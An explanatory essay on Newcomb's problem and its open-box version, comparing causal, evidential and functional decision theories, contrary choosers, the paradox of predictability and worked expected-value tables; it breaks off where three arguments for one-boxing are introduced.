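# Newcomb's Problem with an Open Box and the Impossible Situations It Raises

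## Newcomb's problem with a closed box and with an open box

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A person must choose whether to take one box or both, after a very reliable predictor has forecast the choice and placed the money in the boxes based on that forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about the answer. In the original version, called the closed-box problem here, the box that may hold a million dollars is opaque. In a later version, the open-box problem, the chooser sees what that box holds before choosing. Many writers call this version the transparent Newcomb problem.

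Opening the box raises a new difficulty. Suppose the predictor is never wrong, and puts the million in the box only for people who will leave a smaller sum behind when they see it. Someone who would take everything can never find the million there, so asking what that person should do on finding it is apparently asking about an impossible situation. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a question has an answer, and about what the answer is.

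### The closed box

There are two boxes in front of you. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Some time ago, a predictor with an excellent record studied you and predicted what you would do. Her filling rule was to put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and to leave it empty if she predicted two-boxing. She has since gone away, and you know all of this.

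Nozick restated the problem for a general audience in a letter that Martin Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), printed in his *Scientific American* column. There Nozick adds that the predictor also leaves the box empty if she expects you to decide by some random event, so tossing a coin is no way out. The payoffs are these:

| | The million is in the box | The box is empty |
|---|---|---|
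| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking one box is that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice. If you take one box, you will almost certainly leave with a million, and if you take both, with a thousand.

The other argument appeals to dominance. One act dominates another when, with the rest of the world held constant, it sometimes turns out better and never turns out worse. As the columns of the table show, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is in the box, and $1,000 rather than nothing if the box is empty. The money is already there or it isn't, and in both cases you are $1,000 better off taking both boxes.

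Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 would have taken one box and 37 would have taken both. Five proposed some form of cheating. The other 17 rejected the question. Thirteen of them thought its conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four thought that assuming such a predictor exists leads to a contradiction.

If the predictor is never wrong, two cells of the table are impossible. You cannot take one box and find it empty, because she would have foreseen your choice and filled it. You also cannot take both and find the million, because she would have foreseen that and left it out. The only possible outcomes are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. But anyone who argues from dominance relies on the impossible cells. They compare an impossible $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 in the left column, and $1,000 with an impossible $0 in the right.

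Nozick drew a second table that makes the same point, with the columns "she predicts correctly" and "she predicts incorrectly". Two-boxing pays $1,000 if she is correct and $1,001,000 if not. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 if she is correct and $0 if not, so neither act dominates. With a perfect predictor, the incorrect column disappears and the choice looks easy.

This does not by itself refute two-boxing. We often compare what we do with things we were never going to do, and a two-boxer can say that the right comparison holds the past constant and varies only the act. Nozick, who favored dominance, supported this with an example. A man knows that his father was either S, who died young of a painful inherited disease, or T, who did not have it. The gene for the disease also produces a scholarly temperament. The man would rather be a scholar than a baseball player, but becoming a scholar would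 be evidence that S was his father and that he will die early. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball, since his career has no influence on who his father was. He concluded that dominance can be set aside only if the act affects the state, not merely because the two are correlated.

The example may not carry over to Newcomb's problem. Nozick himself warned that a clear case does not settle an unclear one unless somebody can explain why the unclear one is less clear. Discussing a similar medical case in *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say the difference is that the predictor builds an accurate model of the chooser and works out what the chooser will do, and nothing in a disease does that. Much of the later argument is about whether this difference should matter to someone deciding what to take.

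### Causal and evidential decision theory

Each of the two arguments has grown into a general theory of choice. Both theories are rules for maximising expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. Yudkowsky and Soares write the form they share as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, x is whatever the chooser has observed, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, each with a value U(o). The term P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o occurs on the supposition that the chooser does a after observing x. The theories differ in how to make that supposition.

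In evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news, given what you have observed. You evaluate each act using the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a, x), the probability of outcome o given act a and observation x. In causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects are best, using P(o | do(a), x) instead. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting the act to a, recalculating everything causally downstream of it, and leaving everything else as it was.

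Take a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and let dollars stand for utility. For EDT the sums are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing at one point, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 when they work the same sum for their own theory.)

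For CDT, write p for the probability that the million is in the box. Your act does not cause the box to be full or empty, so p is the same in both lines:

- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The calculation doesn't use the predictor's 99% accuracy, which affects only how large p should be. A follower of CDT who knows how they will decide should expect p to be small, because the predictor can follow this reasoning as well as they can.

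Both sides agree that followers of CDT usually go home with a thousand dollars. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), named after the taunt it answers, Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time they chose, there was no million to be had, because the predictor had reserved it for people she expected to act irrationally. Following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of causal decision theory, he concludes that a good enough predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis does not claim that this should persuade one-boxers, who consider an act rational precisely because they confidently expect it to come with a million, and he calls the result a standoff.

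The theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If R is the probability that she is right, one-boxing has the higher value under EDT when R × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, that is, when R is greater than 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers reported this figure.

R needs a careful definition, though. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. A high overall success rate is not enough. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always predicts two-boxing is right 99% of the time, but the box is always empty, so one-boxing is no evidence that it contains money.

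EDT also has a gap that matters once the predictor is perfect. P(o | a, x) is undefined when the chooser is certain not to take the act, because one cannot condition on an event of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares have their EDT chooser skip such acts. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with noticing that, as a result, a chooser who starts out certain of two-boxing will two-box, and one who starts out certain of one-boxing will one-box, whatever the payoffs. Lewis thought that a person who is still deliberating cannot be certain in this way. That seems right for most people most of the time, but it is harder to maintain for a chooser who has just seen something that, given a perfect predictor, settles what they will do.

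### The open box

In the open-box problem, both boxes are transparent. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, the predictor puts the million in the big box if and only if she predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing that both boxes are full*. The closed-box problem doesn't need the italicized condition, because every chooser sees the same thing and the predictor only has to forecast one choice. In the open-box problem, a person might choose differently depending on whether the big box is full or empty, so the rule has to specify which choice counts.

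The open-box version developed gradually. One of Gardner's readers, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, had suggested that the contents of the box might be unsettled until someone opens it, as an electron's path is in some quantum experiments. Nozick answered by imagining a box that is transparent only on its far side, where someone else stares into it for a week before you choose, while you still can't see inside. It seemed to him that this left the decision much the same. Gibbard and Harper went further in 1978 with a chooser who learns what the opaque box held before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the version with two transparent boxes to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), and most later discussion uses that version.

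Under the new filling rule, only part of the predictor's record can be checked. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, describes a predictor who has been right in a couple of dozen games, in the sense that everyone who saw a full box went on to one-box. Some people who saw an empty box protested that they would have one-boxed too. Nobody can check this, because the prediction was about what they would do if they saw a full box, and they never saw one.

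### Updating, policies and three newer theories

Updating means changing your probabilities to fit what you have observed before you compare acts. In the closed-box problem there is little to update on, because you see the same thing whatever the predictor did. In the open-box problem, once you have seen the million and updated, its probability is 1 whichever act you consider, so one-boxing gets you $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets you $1,001,000. One-boxing is no longer evidence that the box is full, and it never had any effect on the contents, so followers of EDT two-box here, as followers of CDT do. A predictor who knows this will rarely show either of them a full box.

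The alternative is to evaluate a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation you might make, including observations you never do make. The open-box problem has two possible observations (full and empty) and two acts, which makes four policies:

- one-box whatever you see;
- two-box whatever you see;
- one-box if the big box is full and two-box if it is empty;
- two-box if it is full and one-box if it is empty.

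You can rank these policies before looking, when it is still open whether the box is full, which depends on what kind of person the predictor takes you to be. Under the filling rule above, only your policy for a full box affects whether she fills it. Your policy for an empty box affects only how much you collect if she has left it empty.

Three newer theories build on this or something close to it, and all three came from researchers asking how an artificial agent should make decisions. In timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, you choose the output of the computation you are running, wherever it is run, including in a predictor's model of you. In the basic form of TDT, you still update on what you see.

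In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, you follow the policy that was best given what you believed before you observed anything. Your observations determine which part of the policy you carry out, but they give you no reason to rank the policies again.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares describe in their paper, you pick the best output of your decision function, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including the prediction. Their formula compares single acts, although they prefer a version that compares policies.

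### Three meanings of "impossible"

Gardner's readers who called the problem impossible usually objected on grounds of physics or free will. George Fredericks, a physicist, argued that the predictor would have to gather information faster than light. Others thought that a choice someone can foresee is not a genuine choice. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, whom Neal quotes, claimed in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits the whole intended description.

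Neal thinks this is wrong for modestly accurate predictors. He argues that ordinary statistics about people could give a forecast accurate enough for EDT and CDT to conflict, though he thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. The 0.5005 threshold supports his first point, since a forecast only slightly better than chance is enough.

Those are all doubts about whether the predictor could exist. The open box raises other difficulties, which remain whatever powers we grant her. People discussing them call three different things "impossible".

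Sometimes the filling rule itself is impossible, meaning that no predictor could follow it for every chooser. Suppose the predictor's rule is to fill an open box if and only if the chooser will in fact one-box. Arbital points out that she cannot follow this rule for someone who two-boxes on seeing the million and one-boxes on seeing an empty box.

Lewis had already found a similar defect in a rule for filling the box in the closed-box problem. His predictor announces that she will leave the million if and only if she predicts the choice that is irrational by the standard of EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers can expect the million, which makes one-boxing rational. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing. If the two choices are tied, she never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and there is no tie. Every case leads to a contradiction, which does not arise from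 the predictor's skill.

In other cases nothing is wrong with the rule, but a chooser with a particular policy can't make a certain observation. If the predictor is perfect, a person who would two-box on seeing the million never sees it. One-boxers regularly see a full box, so the contradiction appears only when we add the two-boxing policy to the description. Arbital's article avoids the difficulty by stipulating that the predictor might be wrong next time. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, would-be two-boxers find the million about once in a hundred games, and we can ask without paradox what they should do then.

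The remaining kind of impossibility lies in something the chooser supposes while deliberating. A decision procedure can be treated as a fixed mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 always equals 7336. If the function in fact returns "one-box", then asking what would follow if it returned "two-box" means asking what would follow if a mathematical fact were false. Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for a conditional whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible. Making the predictor fallible does not remove this impossibility, because the function has only one output however well or badly she predicts it.

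Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT requires such suppositions and that nobody has a satisfactory account of them. They regard the gap as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. That comparison is more reassuring for a chooser who has not yet worked out what their own function returns than for one who already knows.

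## The chooser who does the opposite of what was predicted

The simplest filling rule for an open box is to fill it if and only if the chooser will take one box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, find this rule in papers by the philosophers David Gauthier and Frank Arntzenius. Arbital's objection that no predictor can follow the rule for every chooser is easy to check by trying both predictions on each of the four policies.

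| Your policy | She predicts one-boxing and fills the box | She predicts two-boxing and leaves it empty | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | You one-box (right) | You one-box (wrong) | One |
| Always two-box | You two-box (wrong) | You two-box (right) | One |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | You one-box (right) | You two-box (right) | Both |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | You two-box (wrong) | You one-box (wrong) | Neither |

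The predictor can easily predict people who make the same choice whatever they see in the box. If you would one-box when the box is full and two-box when it is empty (the conforming policy), either prediction would come true. The rule therefore doesn't determine what she puts in the box, and you could leave with either a million or a thousand.

If you follow the contrary policy, two-boxing when the box is full and one-boxing when it is empty, the predictor is wrong whatever she predicts. Lowering her advertised accuracy to 99% doesn't solve the problem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the contrary policy also falsifies the merely statistical claim that 99% of one-boxing goes with a full box and 99% of two-boxing with an empty one. Both figures are zero for a contrary chooser.

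The predictor could protect her record by choosing whom to play. Suppose a tenth of the population is contrary, and she is always right about everyone else. To be right in 99% of her games, she would have to turn away ten out of every eleven contrary people. The philosopher Christopher Meacham goes further and stipulates that nobody may follow a contrary policy. That makes the problem consistent, but it is an awkward fix, because anyone who can see into the box can easily follow such a policy.

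### Predicting the response to one observation

The more common repair, already built into Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, is to ask what you would do on seeing one particular thing. Every policy gives exactly one answer to that. She might ask about a full box, about an empty box, or about both. If she is never wrong, the payoffs are these:

| Your policy | Filled if you would one-box on seeing it full | Filled if you would one-box on seeing it empty | Filled if you would one-box either way |
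|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

The contrary chooser gets the largest sum in the table. Suppose the predictor bases her prediction on what you would do if you saw that the box was empty. She works out that you would one-box, so she puts the million in. You then see the million and take both boxes, for $1,001,000. Her prediction isn't wrong, because it was about what you would do if you saw an empty box, and you never saw one.

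So whether one-boxing on a visible million is profitable depends on both how good the predictor is and which of your responses she goes by. If she goes by your response to an empty box, leaving the thousand dollars beside a visible million gains you nothing, and you should take both even under a theory that ranks whole policies. The difficult choice is now at the empty box, where you have to be willing to leave the thousand dollars and get nothing. If the predictor is perfect, people who really are willing to do this never see an empty box, so for them that is now the impossible observation.

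Under the usual rule, the predictor decides whether to fill the box based on how you would respond to seeing it full. If the predictor is never wrong, people who always one-box and people who conform both find the million, so they do equally well. The contrary chooser does worst of all. The predictor foresees that they would take both boxes if they saw the million, so it leaves the box empty, and they then take only that box and get nothing.

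If the predictor goes by how the chooser would respond to a full box, a chooser who does the opposite of what was predicted finds an empty one. Like the players in Arbital's story who protested at an empty box, this chooser never gets to test her prediction about a full one. If she goes by the response to an empty box, the chooser finds a full one and again has no chance to defy her.

### Why the repair removes the circle

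MacDermott and colleagues explain the repair using causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The arrows must not form a loop, because you calculate each variable's probabilities from the variables that point to it, and in a loop you can't calculate any variable first.

In the open-box problem, the decision depends on the prediction, because the chooser sees what is in the box and reacts to it. If we also make the prediction depend on the decision, the dependence is circular. This circularity doesn't arise in the closed-box problem, where the decision doesn't depend on the prediction.

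The solution is to give every variable a "mechanism", a second variable that determines how the first responds to whatever influences it. The mechanism of a decision is the chooser's decision rule, which is the same as a policy when there is only one decision. The policy influences the decision directly. It also influences the mechanism that produces the prediction, and the prediction influences the decision. No arrow leads back to the policy, so there is no loop.

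MacDermott and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, an accurate prediction should depend on the chooser's policy, or decision rule, and not on the decision itself. You can then assign any probabilities to the predictions given each policy, and any to the decisions given each prediction, without contradiction. A predictor can safely base its prediction on how the chooser would respond to a full box, because that response is part of the policy.

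The principle guarantees that the problem is consistent, but the predictor may still be unable to forecast the act. Even if she knows every detail of the chooser's contrary policy, she may have no way to fill the box that matches what the chooser then does. The repair gives her a different task, which she can carry out for every chooser.

A policy can also depend on things other than the box. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, treat a random choice as a fixed response to a random signal that the chooser observes. Arbital describes a way to profit from this and credits it to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. You have until the end of the day to choose, and you resolve to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 share index rises that day. If you see a full box, the predictor has foreseen that you will one-box, and therefore that the index will rise, so you can buy call options, which pay off if it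 does. This information could easily be worth more than the million. Few people would expect a predictor of human choices to foresee the stock market, but she must do so to be right about every policy.

### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers were arguing about contrary choosers before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considered a person who wants above all to falsify any prediction about them. This person also has all the predictor's information and time to work out what follows from it. Scriven argued that nobody can rationally predict what such a person will choose.

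His proof starts by supposing that the predictor's information correctly implies which option the person will choose. The person can draw the same conclusion and, being determined to defy the prediction, will choose something else. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

The chooser can defy a prediction even if the predictor never announces it. It was already known that publishing a forecast can falsify it, and forecasters can usually avoid this by keeping the forecast secret, but secrecy doesn't help against someone who can reconstruct it. Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem. Just as some formula remains unprovable however much we strengthen a formal system of the right kind, there are new predictions the predictor can't make however much she learns. He also noted that a person with n options can falsify the predictions of at most n − 1 predictors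 at once, so someone choosing between one box and two can be sure of defying only one predictor.

Lewis, who later defended two-boxing, and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed, without noticing, that predictor and chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out where the chooser's reasoning will lead, and the chooser has to repeat the predictor's reasoning. The more calculation either of them does, the more the other needs. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that any pair of amounts would let both finish. Without that assumption, Scriven has shown only that every possible predictor could meet some chooser who defeats her, not that any one chooser could defeat every predictor.

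This seems to me a good answer for a closed box, where the chooser can learn the prediction only by calculating it.

 Once the box is open, the chooser can read the prediction off its contents, and the amount of calculation stops mattering.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, analyse this case, in which the predictor must reveal her prediction. If P is the prediction and A is the act, each either 0 or 1, she is right if P = A. The contrary chooser makes sure that A = not-P, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which has no solution.

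More generally, if the act is some function f of the revealed prediction, she needs a solution to

P = f(P)

With two possible predictions, there are four such functions, and they match the four policies in the first table. Always one-boxing and always two-boxing are constant functions, so each has one solution. Conforming, which Rummens and Cuypers call fatalist, gives P = P, which any prediction satisfies.

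The chooser doesn't need free will, or even a mind, to defy a prediction. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box that flashes a green light when given the prediction "red" and a red light when given "green". Giving the predictor more knowledge or a faster computer makes no difference, because the box always acts after it receives the prediction. Ismael compares this to a time-travel story about a rocket that fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on. The probe's arrival turns the switch on, so the rocket apparently fires the probe if and only if it doesn't.

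Rummens and Cuypers add that an observer outside the universe could still foresee everything, including the predictor's mistake, because the chooser can't react to that observer's forecast. Rummens later admits, in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), that the idea of an outside observer is not well defined. But he also notes that a predictor inside the universe may privately know the right answer and be unable to reveal it without making it false. A predictor who uses an open box is in this position. Once she has filled it for a contrary chooser, she can know that they will take everything, but she can't make the contents agree with what she knows.

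Philosophers agree less about what this shows about determinism. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, uses it to argue that laws of nature summarise what happens rather than produce it. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that it has any bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. The open-box problem doesn't depend on who is right, since P = not-P has no solution on either view.

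### The halting objection

Some critics argue that a perfect predictor would have to solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any computer program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. As Dorst explains, the proof has the same structure as the paradox of predictability. If a machine could always tell whether a program will stop, we could build a program that uses the machine to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. It would run forever if the machine predicted that it would stop, and stop if the machine predicted that it would run forever, so the machine would be wrong about it.

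A chooser could likewise try to simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what she predicts. The critics say that a predictor who is right about every possible chooser is doing what Turing proved impossible.

One reply is that Turing's proof concerns programs with unlimited time, but people have only a limited time to choose. To predict someone who can carry out at most a billion steps of reasoning, the predictor only needs to run those billion steps. If they have reached no decision by then, she can leave the box empty. She does need more computing power than the chooser, but the story usually assumes she has it, and the chooser then can't simulate her in full. "Never wrong" can therefore mean only that she is never wrong about choosers whose reasoning she can run in full, which is all that Newcomb's problem requires.

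The reply doesn't make the simple rule work for an open box, because the chooser only has to look inside. The contrary policy would take two lines of code, and anyone can work out what it does in each case. Victor Gijsbers had traced every example of the paradox to undecidability, the kind of limit Turing found. Rummens similarly answers that in some clear examples everything is decidable and the prediction still fails. More computing power therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Asking what the chooser would do after one specified observation would solve it, because the predictor can run the chooser's policy on that observation and write down the result.

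### Is the closed-box problem impossible too?

Opening the box may only expose a contradiction that was already in the problem. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak, 2005) defends this "no-box" view, on which neither choice is right because the problem is incoherent. Slezak writes the chooser's plan as "I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts", and adds that the demon predicts whatever the chooser chooses. Together these give "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which Slezak compares to the Liar paradox, the sentence that denies its own truth. In his view, the predictor works like a mirror, and the chooser is playing against themselves.

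The substitution is fine, but he starts from the contrary policy, which is to do the opposite of what was predicted. A chooser facing an opaque box can't carry this out without knowing what the predictor expects, and Nozick never says that the chooser wants to defy her. An ordinary two-boxer intends to take both boxes whatever she predicted.

Slezak also proposes an experiment that is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding. A computer could use that signal to credit the opaque box with a million dollars, or with nothing, before the person is aware of the decision. He thinks this would show how futile it is to include a prediction of your own behavior in your deliberation. But if the apparatus worked, people would choose and go home with some amount of money, so the situation would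 be possible even though the reasoning might be futile.

Slezak's argument needs some way for the chooser to learn the prediction just by thinking. The blogger thiagovscoelho, who had already argued in *Against Newcomb* (2025) that nobody ever faces the problem, supplies one. thiagovscoelho (2026), in *Newcomb's problem is incoherent*, lists four assumptions:

- you know that the predictor is accurate;
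- you know that you will do whatever you think best;
- you know what you think best;
- you don't know what she predicted.

These assumptions can't all be true. If you think one-boxing is best, you know that you will one-box, so you know that she predicted it and that the box is full. Two-boxing then seems best. If you instead begin by thinking two-boxing is best, you can likewise infer that she predicted it and that the box is empty. Dropping any one assumption removes the contradiction, but thiagovscoelho thinks the result is no longer Newcomb's problem.

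The four assumptions conflict only if the chooser is certain of the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a committed one-boxer can be 99% confident that the box is full. That confidence falls short of knowledge, so there is no contradiction. Nozick's predictor was very reliable but not infallible, so the argument doesn't apply to the problem as he posed it.

Even with a perfect predictor, the assumption that you don't know what she predicted is the easiest to give up. You can't see inside the opaque box, but you can work out what it holds without breaking the rules of the problem. One-boxers expect to find a million in it, and two-boxers who know they will take both boxes expect it to be empty. Both sides can work out what they will win, yet they still disagree about what to do.

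You know the box is full only because you are going to one-box. If you change your mind, you lose your reason for thinking that the million is there, which is a problem for the argument that you ought to take both boxes once you know the box is full. If you saw the million in an open box, you could change your mind and it would still be in front of you.

Causal decision theorists will say that the money can't vanish from a closed box either. This is true, but it is the old dominance argument, which doesn't depend on knowing what you will do. Their reasoning is also stable, because after they conclude that two-boxing is best and infer that the box is empty, they still think two-boxing is best.

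Another way to resist is to agree with Lewis that people who are still deliberating can't be certain what they will do. Slezak quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi's remark that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that you can't coherently assign probabilities to your own options while you are choosing among them. Slezak takes this to support his diagnosis, but it also offers a way out. If you don't yet know what you will choose, you can't infer what the box holds, so the circular reasoning never starts. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) proposes a principle for rational choosers that rules out such paradoxical, self-referential reasoning, and applies it to Newcomb's problem.

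The remaining case is a person who has decided but still has time to switch. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue that a rational person's intentions must stay coherent over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which works only if the golfer follows through, and conclude that one-boxing is right. Two-boxers can reply that an extra thousand dollars is a good reason not to follow through.

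## An open box and a predictor who is right 99 times in 100

Suppose the predictor decides whether to fill the box by predicting what you would do if you saw it full, and is right 99 times in 100 whether you would take one box or both. Whatever your policy, you could then find the box full or empty, so we can ask what someone whose policy is to take both boxes should do on finding the million.

Compare two people who would both take the thousand dollars from an empty box and who differ only in what they would do at a full one. In 100 games they can expect these results:

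| What you would do at a full box | Games with a full box | Games with an empty box | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 99, at $1,000,000 each | 1, at $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-box | 1, at $1,001,000 | 99, at $1,000 each | $11,000 |

When the box is full, the two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than the one-boxer, and when it is empty, they leave with the same amount. Yet the two-boxer earns $979,010 less on average, because the predictor rarely shows them a full box. Both sides can accept these figures, but they disagree about which comparison should guide someone who is already looking at the million.

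### Why followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the problem with three imaginary choosers: Carl, who follows CDT; Eve, who follows EDT; and Fiona, who follows FDT. When Carl and Eve see a full box, they each compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes, but for different reasons.

Carl reasons just as he does about a closed box. When he sees the million, he learns only that p, the probability that it is there, is 1.

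Opening the box changes Eve's answer, because her act is no longer evidence about what the box holds. It is still evidence about whether the predictor judged her correctly, but she is paid for what is in the boxes, not for the predictor's accuracy.

Because the predictor errs once in a hundred games, Eve can also give some probability to two-boxing when the box is full. If she gave it zero probability, she couldn't evaluate that choice.

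### Subjunctive dependence

Fiona's reasoning relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, and you see 7336 on one, you can be fairly sure the other shows it too, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior subjunctively depends on that function.

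Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the calculators would agree even without a common cause, such as the history of arithmetic on Earth. If the second calculator were across the universe, where aliens had discovered arithmetic for themselves, the displays would still match. They also count ordinary causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively.

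Mere correlation doesn't qualify. The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

An accurate model of Fiona's decision function is enough for the predictor, who can keep it in her head, in a computer or in notes on scratch paper. She doesn't have to make decisions the way Fiona does. If the model is imperfect, her prediction still depends on Fiona's decision function, but less strongly. Similarly, if two calculators did the same calculation and a cosmic ray occasionally corrupted a digit, you could still infer one's display from the other's.

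### FDT's formula and graph

In CDT and FDT alike, the chooser needs a set of probabilities P, a graph G of what depends on what, and an observation x. V is the value of the outcome and E its expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares define the two choices as follows:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

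In his formula, Carl sets the variable "Act", which stands for what his body does. In hers, Fiona sets a variable that stands for what her decision function returns, and then recalculates everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

They also use the observation differently. Carl conditions on x, which removes every case in which the box is empty. Fiona uses x only to pick out which output to set, so the empty-box cases stay in her calculation. (The expression that Yudkowsky and Soares print for the open box does include the condition that the box is full, but their arithmetic leaves it out, as the general formula requires.)

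The name FDT appears on both sides of its own formula. On the right it only names a variable in Fiona's model, and she can try out different values for that variable without knowing its actual value, so the formula isn't circular. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can contain and use an accurate description of itself.

In the open-box problem, Fiona's graph has two of these variables, or nodes. One is the output of her function when the input is "full", and the other is its output when the input is "empty". The arrows work like this:

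- The output on "full" influences the prediction, because that is what the predictor tries to forecast. Whether she is accurate this time also influences it.
- The prediction determines whether the box is full.
- The prediction therefore also determines which of the two outputs controls Fiona's act. If the box is full, she does what her function returns on "full". If it is empty, she does what it returns on "empty".

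When Fiona sees a full box, she sets her output for "full" and leaves her output for "empty" unchanged. If she supposes that her output for "full" is "two-box", the supposed prediction changes too, and the box is empty in 99% of the cases she is considering. In those cases, her body never carries out her current reasoning, because that reasoning is her response to a full box.

Fiona believes throughout that the million is in front of her, even while she supposes something that contradicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such suppositions to notes on scratch paper, which a chooser uses to work out what to do and then throws away. Whether she can coherently suppose that a fixed function returns something it doesn't return is a separate problem. Programs that prove things about themselves make that problem more precise.

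### Calculating the values

Let q be the probability Fiona gives to two-boxing at an empty box. Suppose first that her function returns "one-box" on "full":

- With probability 0.99 the predictor is accurate and fills the box. Fiona takes $1,000,000.
- With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong and leaves it empty. Fiona then collects $1,000 with probability q.

The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q.

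Now suppose that it returns "two-box" on "full":

- With probability 0.99 the predictor is accurate and leaves the box empty. Fiona collects $1,000 with probability q.
- With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong and fills the box. Fiona takes $1,001,000.

This gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first term as "$110,00".)

One-boxing wins whatever q is. Since the output on "empty" has no influence on the prediction, Fiona does best to take the thousand dollars when the box is empty, so q should be 1. Setting q to 1 or 0 in the two formulas gives the values of all four policies:

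| | Two-box if empty (q = 1) | One-box if empty (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box if full | $990,010 | $990,000 |
| Two-box if full | $11,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to one-box when the box is full and two-box when it is empty. On average, this earns $10 more than one-boxing in the closed-box problem, because a one-boxer whom the predictor misjudges gets nothing there but can see the empty box here and take the thousand dollars.

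The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. With q = 1 and accuracy R, one-boxing is better when

R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000 > (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000

which simplifies to R > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%. The corresponding threshold for EDT and a closed box was 50.05%. It is lower here because a one-boxer gives up the thousand dollars only when the box is full, whereas in the closed-box problem they give it up every time.

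### Three arguments for leaving the thousand dollars

These figures will not persuade Carl, who rejects the way Fiona calculates them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments that don't start from FDT's formula.

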